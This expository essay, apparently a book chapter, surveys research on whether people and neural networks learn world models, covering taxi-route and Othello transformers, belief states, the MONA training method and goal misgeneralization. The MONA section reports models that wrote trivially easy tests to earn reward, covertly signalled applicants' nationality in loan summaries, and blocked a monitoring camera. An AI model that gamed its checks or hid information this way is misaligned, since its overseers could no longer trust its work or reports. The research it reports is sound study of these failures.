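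The astronauts moved too early, as if they expected the ball to keep speeding up. Suppose a catcher starts to move when she judges that the ball is 0.2 seconds away. If she assumes Earth's gravity, she expects the ball to travel an extra 20 centimetres in that time (½ × 9.8 × 0.2²), so she starts when it is 20 centimetres too far away. This makes her only 0.07 seconds early when the ball moves at 2.7 metres per second, but 0.28 seconds early at 0.7 metres per second, which is why slow balls are the best test.

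Accounts differ on how well astronauts adapt. According to *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, those in the 2001 study were still timing their movements for Earth's gravity after 15 days, although people in later virtual-reality experiments partly adapted to artificial gravities within a few trials. Paris Descartes University's *I float therefore I am in space* (2015) reports that the brain changes its strategy, but only after several days in space.

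The natural reading is that people have a model fitted to ordinary conditions, which goes wrong outside them. A learned habit could also explain the early movements in orbit, and it assumes less. A catcher might have learned on Earth to move when a ball of a certain speed is at a certain distance, and would then move too early in orbit. The habit would reflect the effect of Earth's gravity on the ball, but it couldn't predict anything else about falling objects. In the terms used for the couriers, it would be part of a policy and not a world model.

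Similar errors in other tasks make a single habit a less likely explanation. Senot, Zago and colleagues (2012), in *When Up Is Down in 0g*, note that people start to intercept a ball slightly earlier when it comes from above than from below, whatever its actual motion. *In space, the brain continues to anticipate gravity* (Focus on Belgium, 2026) reports a study led by Philippe Lefèvre of UCLouvain, which found that astronauts who had spent several months on the International Space Station still gripped objects more tightly than necessary, as if the objects might fall. One shared assumption about gravity would explain all of these results, but so would several separate habits, since every participant had learned to catch and hold things on Earth.

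### How far a learned correction spreads

People in the catching studies already had a lifetime of practice. Experimenters can control practice much more closely by teaching people something new in the laboratory and then testing how far it carries over. In a common design, a participant moves her hand, which she can't see, to steer a cursor to a target, and the computer rotates the cursor's path. If the cursor goes 30 degrees to the right of her hand's direction, she has to learn to move 30 degrees to the left of the target.

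Krakauer and colleagues (2000) compared people who practised in one direction with people who practised in several. After practice in one direction, the correction did not carry over fully to the others. Only people who had practised in several directions learned to correct for the rotation in general. A person could therefore reliably hit the one target they had practised on and still move wrongly towards a target elsewhere on the screen, although the same rotation applied to both.

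How far the correction spreads doesn't depend only on distance from the practised target. *Just Do It*, an experiment with 22 people, tested two sets of unpractised targets. People showed no detectable change in how they reached for one set, but their reaches for the other had turned by 11.3 degrees on average. Reaching for a target in the second set also disturbed what people had learned, and their error on the practised target rose by 4.9 degrees on the next attempt.

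*Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement* (Day, Roemmich and colleagues, 2016) helps to explain why such results can look uneven. Participants said where they were aiming, and learning spread outwards from that direction rather than from the direction in which the hand moved. An experimenter who measures transfer from the hand's path could therefore find less on one side than on the other, and mistake a difference caused by the wrong starting point for a gap in what people had learned.

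How widely learning spreads also depends on the kind of change. In *Context-dependent generalization*, learning spread more widely when the computer shifted the cursor by a fixed amount than when it rotated the cursor's path, at least when the targets were laid out to suit each change. A narrow spread in one task therefore doesn't imply a narrow spread in another.

These experiments measure where a correction affects movement, which is not quite the same as where a person has learned how the cursor behaves. Someone who practises on one target may have learned where the cursor goes when she moves her hand in a certain direction, which would be a small piece of a world model. Or she may have learned only to aim further left for that target. If she then misses a target on the other side of the screen, either explanation could account for it. She could also have worked out the rotation correctly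 but failed to apply it to the new target.

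## Experiments on networks with narrow or single-step training

Neural networks are easier to investigate than people because researchers can choose every example a network learns from, and can then read and alter its internal activity.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to give driving directions in Manhattan. The networks were never given the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which here stood for places and moves, and gives a probability for every possible next token.

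Vafa and colleagues trained some networks only on the shortest route between each pair of places. They trained others on "noisy" shortest paths, for which they varied the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third group on random walks, in which the taxi wandered before it arrived. The shortest-path data contained no detours, while in the random-walk data taxis reached the same intersection by many roundabout routes.

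All three networks did well by ordinary standards. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest. At almost every step, the move that a network rated most likely was legal.

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a model of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that always rates the seven columns equally likely contains no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different positions can also allow the same moves for many turns, so a good test has to cover more than the next move.

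Their compression test uses two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. The taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The experimenters sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one route. The network fails if it gives any move in them a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other route. The distinction test uses two different situations and considers the continuations that are possible only in the first. It measures how many of these the network accepts in the first situation and rejects in the second.

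Finally, they forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The last five columns of the table give the percentage of trips that were valid at each detour rate.

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
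| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A network with a coherent map could easily handle a detour, because it would only need to find a route from the taxi's new location. The shortest-path network could probably have produced that route if a new trip had started there. But its training data contained no trips with wrong turns, and it didn't treat reaching a location by detour the same as starting there.

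The random-walk network also made errors. Its success rate at 75 per cent detours fell from 74 to 51 per cent when the experimenters forced the move it rated least likely instead of a random one.

The random walks also supplied the most data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for shortest paths, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the type of route from the amount of data. More data alone probably doesn't explain the result. The noisy set had 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest-path set, and Vafa and colleagues used it to train a network about 17 times larger, but that network did no better on compression or detours.

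### Looking for the map inside the network

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They generated 6,400 trips and added a false street only when a trip made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. A map drawn from correct trips with random mistakes inserted at the same rate was much more accurate. They concluded that the network's errors were more than occasional slips and that its model of the city was incoherent.

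Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activations and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over trips that passed through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. They could tell where the taxi was from the resulting patterns, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

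To test whether the network used these patterns, the researchers started with a taxi one move from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for the taxi's location and added the pattern for another intersection, which was also one move from the destination but in a different direction. For 94 per cent of the intersections tested, the network chose the right move for the new location in more than half of the trials.

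So far, this shows only that the network tracks where the taxi is. A world model, as Richens and colleagues use the term, must also predict where each move leads. Beckmann and colleagues therefore inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a legal move and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network had learned an approximate transition function for most of Manhattan, although it was trained only to predict the next move.

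The network's moves suggested a nonsensical map because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It fits more than 4,500 patterns into a small part of its activations, so the signal for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true location is normally the strongest, but it weakens on unfamiliar trips. Training trips typically began 9 moves from the destination, whereas the trips used to draw the map typically began 32 moves away. When the signal for a wrong intersection is stronger, the network may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location.

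As a check, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's pattern after every move. This raised the proportion of trips without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the taxi's location therefore explains some of the failures. But more than a quarter of detour trips still failed, so either the correction was incomplete or something else was also wrong.

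They found much less of a map in the networks with narrower training.

| What Beckmann and colleagues measured | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections they could identify at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the encoded location usually produced the right move | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Moves for which they could decode the next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
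| Typical error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The goal compass is a set of activations that encode the direction from the taxi to its destination. If experimenters set it to north, the taxi drives north. The shortest-path network had a fairly good compass but very little of a map, so it is an example of narrow competence without a general world model. Failing to decode a map is weaker evidence than decoding one, because a network could store locations in a form the method misses. Vafa and colleagues used a different method and could decode the current intersection from the shortest-path network in 91 per cent of cases. But the network's performance collapsed under detours, which also suggests that it had no map it could use.

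The training target matters as well as the variety of the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second target, the network's own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk networks of the same size and found that this target raised the proportion of correctly decoded next intersections from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent. The more accurate map barely improved success on detours, which rose from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

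### Expert and random games of Othello

A similar comparison between narrow and broad training uses Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both networks received only the sequence of squares played and had to predict the next one.

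The move ranked highest by the network trained on random games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the network trained on championship games. Memorising games can't explain the low error rate. When Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02 per cent.

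They also trained a small decoder to read the board from each network's activations. At best, it got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong for the championship network and 1.7 per cent for the random-game network, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network. By altering the activations so that the decoder read one square differently, they could steer the network's predictions towards moves that suited the altered board.

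Vafa and colleagues applied their own tests to the same two networks. The random-game network scored 0.98 on compression, and the championship network scored zero. With random detours on 10 per cent of moves, 97 per cent of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5 per cent of the championship network's. Experts rarely make bad moves, so a network trained on their games learns little about the board positions that follow such moves.

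The random-game network was also trained on nearly 180 times as many games, so this result can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained networks on different numbers of games and measured how often the move they ranked highest was illegal. These are its results for one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model design.

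| Training games | Illegal moves after championship training | Illegal moves after random-game training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| 20,000 | 34.7% | 70.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 43.6% |
| 2 million | – | 29.0% |
| Full set | 28.1% | 5.2% |

With 20,000 games each, the championship network made about half as many illegal moves as the random-game network. The random-game network needed about 2 million games to match a network trained on the full championship set of fewer than 150,000. But the experimenters tested each network on the kind of games it had learned from, and expert games are more predictable. Narrow data can therefore produce good results on familiar cases sooner, but those results don't show that the network has learned the rules any better. None of these figures measure compression or detours, so it remains unknown how much of the random-game network's advantage came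 from variety alone.

Broad training doesn't guarantee coherence either. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures this kind of consistency.

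### Orbits without Newton's laws

Besides adding detours to a familiar task, researchers can test what a network has learned by giving it a new task in the same situation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Kepler could predict a planet's position from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also answered other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. The experiment tested whether a network trained only to predict positions had learned anything like Newton's laws.

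"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The transformer was then trained a little further to output the force on each planet. Given 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

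In a larger test, they trained the network on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three did not include distance at all. When they repeated the search with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

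Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had learned separate rules for particular samples. The strange formulas don't establish this by themselves, because a search program will return some formula even if the outputs are close to noise. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence that the network couldn't apply Newton's law to the new task.

Part of the explanation may be that the orbits carried little information about a planet's mass, to which the force is proportional. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so a planet's own mass had almost no effect on its path, and a network could predict the path perfectly without estimating the mass. This doesn't explain the formulas that omit distance, since the network received the positions of both the planet and the sun.

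By the definition used for the couriers, the orbit network has a very accurate model of what happens next. Nobody acts in these solar systems, so there are no effects of actions to predict. But the network has no way to use its knowledge for a new question. A network can therefore predict accurately without having reusable understanding, and an argument about whether it "has a world model" may be about which of the two someone means.

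Vafa and colleagues also tested this kind of reuse in Othello. They trained networks on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and checked whether the networks treated two games alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The networks already trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

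This seems to conflict with the compression score of 0.98 in the earlier study, but that study tested how a network continues a game, while the later one tested what a network learns when it is trained on something else. The networks in the later study may also have learned the game less well, since their first choice was legal only about 90 per cent of the time.

A network that groups positions by their legal moves may still have a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network represented intersections with the same legal moves similarly but could still tell them apart. During training, a smaller network learned which moves were legal before it learned to distinguish individual intersections. The grouping also made mistakes less harmful, because when the network confused two intersections, a move that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

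### Predicting a token is not choosing an action

The taxi and Othello networks learned to predict only one token at a time, but the single-step theorem doesn't apply to them, because they output probabilities instead of choosing actions.

Suppose a network reads the records of courier trips and has to predict where the van goes after a left turn at the market. The van reaches the island 30 per cent of the time. The usual training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. The average penalty is 0.61 if the network gives the island a probability of 0.3, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 1.64 if it gives 0.9. Only 0.3 achieves the minimum, so a perfect one-step predictor must output the transition probability itself, whereas a courier who only has to choose the better turn doesn't need to know it.

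A network also predicts better if it keeps track of things that the latest tokens don't show. If the record shows in the morning that the harbour master is holding the water high, the odds at the drawbridge are different all day. A large collection of text contains many such dependencies, like those between a story's opening and its ending, or between a bug in a program and a later error message.

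Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, investigated whether transformers track hidden states in this way. They trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by processes with a few hidden states. With each new token, an ideal observer of such a sequence updates its belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far.

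One of their processes repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle begins and has just seen the first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the observer doesn't need to remember the first bit until it's time to predict the third. The two possible first bits therefore lead to different belief states with the same next-token probabilities.

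If a transformer encoded only what it needed to predict the next token, it would represent these two belief states the same way. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95). The match with distances between next-token probabilities was much weaker (R² = 0.31). The representation was spread over several layers, not contained in the last one alone, where only the next token matters.

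Shai and colleagues argue generally that a predictor which discards a difference between two histories can't recover it later. This applies directly to a network that carries only a summary of the past forward. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle wait until the third bit before looking up the first two. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is less clear. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without encoding the beliefs in this simple form. Training therefore led their network to encode belief states in a form that perfect prediction did not require.

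The processes had between three and five hidden states and at most three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues note that the full set of beliefs for natural language would not fit into a network's activations, so the network would have to compress them. They didn't test whether the trained network used its representations of beliefs to make its predictions.

### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether a transformer, while processing one token, also computes information that is useful only for later tokens. They call this pre-caching. Under the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the network computes only what is useful for the current token, and the results happen to be useful later too.

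Ordinary training can produce pre-caching even though each prediction concerns only one token. When the network makes a mistake at the tenth token, training adjusts the calculations at that position and at the first nine, because the tenth used their results. Wu and colleagues built a myopic version of training that blocks the adjustments at earlier positions. The difference in performance between ordinary and myopic training shows how much the network gains by preparing for later tokens.

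The first experiment uses a made-up task in which preparation helps. At each position the network receives a random number x. Usually it only has to return x, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to calculate one at each position and store it. The table gives the average error, divided by p.

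| Chance p that the sum is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A network that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sum. The ordinary networks did well, and Wu and colleagues found the stored sines in their activations. The network computed these sines even at p = 0.01, when about 90 per cent of them would never be used.

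The difference between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on natural language. For the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the average prediction penalty was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A similar network that could see only the latest token scored 5.33. The myopic network kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, which suggests that most of the useful information was breadcrumbs.

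Pre-caching mattered more in larger networks. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the Pythia series of language models, and the gap was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. They started these runs from models already trained in the ordinary way, so the result also depends on how well a network adapts to the new method. Current models are far larger than any of these, so the small gap in GPT-2 is weak evidence of how much current models pre-cache.

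How far ahead a network prepares also seems to depend on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's early calculations reveal about the tokens it will produce later. This information faded after the next few tokens for sequences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high for much later tokens in long path-finding problems. The path-finding result held whether networks were trained to predict one token at a time or several.

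### Myopic training as a safety proposal

Some alignment researchers want to make short-sighted agents, which care only about their next step, because an agent that values distant results may have reasons to mislead its overseers or stop them from changing it. Abram Demski's posts on partial agency explore systems that optimize some effects of their outputs and ignore the rest. For example, a forecaster can become more accurate by adjusting its forecasts to fit the world or by making events match them, and we usually want only the first. A forecaster designed this way might know that announcing a bank run would help cause one, but the hope is that it would have no motive to use this knowledge.

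Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned short-sightedness into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

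MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no such incentive when it chooses an action.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. The model with ordinary training learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it earned high rewards for programs that did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

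In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, so its summaries still conveyed nationality. The MONA model didn't, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

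The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn two rewards. Farquhar and colleagues computed agents with different horizons. Those with long horizons blocked the camera, and the MONA agent didn't. All the agents were computed from the same description of the environment, so the difference came from the objective rather than a lack of information.

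MONA makes an agent's training rewards myopic, while the single-step theorem is about agents that can reliably achieve only single-step goals. A MONA agent may become good at long tasks because the overseer's approval guides it through them. If it succeeded at enough varied deep goals, the model recovery theorem would apply to it, however it had been rewarded. A language model trained with MONA also starts with whatever it learned from text, which may include how to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues write that such an agent may "know" how to exploit its reward but have no incentive to do so.

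Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed part of the reward, so that it rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided the subject and passed the information on covertly. They think this was a habit from earlier training. A harmful habit could survive MONA in the same way, and they warn that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue reward hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

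The method also fails if approval depends on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the experimenters based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the covert signals returned. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. And it keeps the agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for later ones whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

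## Goal misgeneralization and the limits of a learned model

MONA changes an agent's reward to give the agent less reason to cheat. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, because the situations in training may not distinguish the intended goal from another one. If the agent then competently pursues the other goal in a new situation, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

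### Lost competence and misdirected competence

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes every episode, but in training a partner that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed this partner skilfully past the obstacles and kept losing points, scoring lower than if it had stood still, even though it could observe its own rewards.

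Shah and colleagues call only the second failure goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but behave in a way that fits a different goal. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as brief further training, would make it do the task well.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new situation and its path looks more like the pursuit of a goal than the output of a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. They compare the two explanations by calculating the path's average probability over all possible goals, and then over all possible rules. Their definition does not require the agent to be capable of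 the intended goal.

They tried this on computer-generated paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. These paths only imitated the two failures, so the test checks the definition and not any trained agent.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. On this view, an agent that stops acting competently has a bad model of the environment, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal has a good model but misunderstands the reward.

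### Three agents in a corridor

Suppose three agents are each tested in a nine-square corridor, starting in the middle, with a coin at the right end. The coin-seeker's goal is to get the coin, the end-seeker's goal is to reach the right end, and the right-presser presses "right" at every step and models nothing. All three walk four squares to the right and collect the coin, so the designers can't tell them apart by repeating this test.

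The designers could move the coin to the left end. They could also block the corridor with a crate to the right of the start. The only way around the crate would be a side passage to the left of the start, so an agent trying to reach the right end would first have to go left.

| Situation | Coin-seeker | End-seeker | Right-presser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at right end | right end | right end | right end |
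| Coin at left end | left end | right end | right end |
| Coin at right end, crate | right end, by the passage | right end, by the passage | stuck at the crate |
| Coin at left end, crate | left end | right end, by the passage | stuck at the crate |

The designers need both changes to identify all three agents. Moving the coin tests an agent's goal, which distinguishes the coin-seeker from the other two, but the end-seeker and the right-presser still behave alike. Adding the crate tests what an agent knows about getting around. That identifies the right-presser but can't distinguish the coin-seeker from the end-seeker. The original test determined neither an agent's goal nor what it knew about getting around.

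The formal comparison of goals with devices gives similar results. In Langosco and colleagues' grid, a device responds only to what is in the square directly ahead of it. A quarter of all such rules move right when that square is empty, but only one of the nine squares in the corridor is the right end. If every rule and every goal is equally likely beforehand, a rule explains the straight walk better than a goal does.

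No such rule can get an agent around the crate. For example, an agent that moves right when the way is clear and left when it isn't would step left from the crate, step right again, and repeat this forever. A goal explains the walk through the side passage much better.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiment resembles the corridor. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still went to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels in their paper *CoinRun*, and their agent missed the coin in 41 per cent of them.

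Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to go right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

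They found similar failures in mazes. The table summarizes the experiments.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right end | coin in a random place | went to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a coloured object | yellow line | yellow gem and red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
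| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Choosing the yellow gem is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training showed which they wanted. In the keys and chests task, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. When keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all.

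### Could a habit do as well?

Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Without it, agents tend to memorise action sequences that stop working as soon as something changes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to reach a goal in the top right corner of a grid, past lava that never moved. When the goal or the lava was somewhere else, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like lost competence, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal.

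This suggests that we can learn something about an agent's model from how it fails. A narrow agent should fail incompetently, like the agent that only presses right when it meets the crate. If an agent keeps reaching the wrong goal in many new situations, it probably has a model that is accurate in those situations.

None of the theorems proves this. The model recovery theorem requires success at many deep goals, and the CoinRun agent seems to have only one goal, which is shallow. The causal model theorem comes closer to proving it, because it concerns a single objective under many changed conditions, and the objective doesn't have to be the one the designers intended. But it assumes that the agent's decisions don't alter the environment, which is false in a game. It also requires good decisions under every change.

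Reaching a goal may also take very little skill. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up on the choice between the gem and the line, and found that even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. The experimenters therefore measured the agents' capabilities separately from their preferences.

CoinRun is more demanding, since touching a monster ends the level, but simply heading right still works surprisingly well. Armstrong and colleagues programmed an agent to choose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving diagonally down to the right. It collected the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the agent trained for 200 million steps. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck.

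These figures understate the difference in skill, because both agents collected the coin mostly by running into it on the way. It would be fairer to compare how often each reaches the end of the level. But even an agent that always reached the end might not have a model. An outfielder can catch many different fly balls with one rule, without predicting where they will land. Similarly, an agent with a few rules, such as "go right" and "jump when a monster is near", might get through levels it had never seen.

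The number of new situations matters less than whether one simple rule would work in all of them. In CoinRun, going right usually works. Success in the mazes is better evidence of a model, because the way to the upper right corner may first lead down or to the left. But the mazes have no loops, so an agent could still reach the corner by following one wall. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to check that the agent takes short routes.

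Even good evidence of this kind covers only the parts of an agent's world model that the wrong goal requires. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the CoinRun agent's score hardly changed. Its choices therefore give almost no evidence of whether it can predict what happens when it touches a coin, just as the robot's choices in the earlier example gave none about the storeroom it never entered. The keys-and-chests agent got around its mazes well, but it sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Its model seems to have worked for the maze but not for the display.

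### How much variety prevents it

Training on levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes can reduce goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level, after which the agent could find the coin anywhere. The maze with cheese needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

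*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels with the coin out of its usual place may not be enough to teach an agent to seek the coin. Suppose an agent can earn at most one point per level, and the coin is moved in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses points only in those levels, so its average score falls by at most 0.01 points. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 points of the best average, it may stop at one that ignores the coin.

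Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the proportion of distinguishing levels is no greater than the shortfall that training tolerates. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and their theorem doesn't cover that.

One proposal is to train the agent on the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the agent's own. A second program, called the adversary, looks for levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores coins that are out of place, the adversary chooses more levels with coins like that.

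If an agent comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average return is provably within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect agent would have no regret on any level. The model recovery theorem also requires a limit on the worst case, not the average.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Under ordinary training, agents in two of the games, versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests, misgeneralized until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

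Training on regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the cheese maze, every version of the method worked when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. The best version was robust in all three games at every proportion tested above zero. However, it used an exact calculation of the best possible return in each level, which is rarely available in practice.

In keys and chests, a version that estimated the best return from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom did well there by luck, and the estimates of the best return were unreliable.

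The method also depends on finding distinguishing levels. If the original training set has none, the adversary must be able to create them, for example by moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stall. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, even if it could still improve on others. With their modified method, the agent continued to learn.

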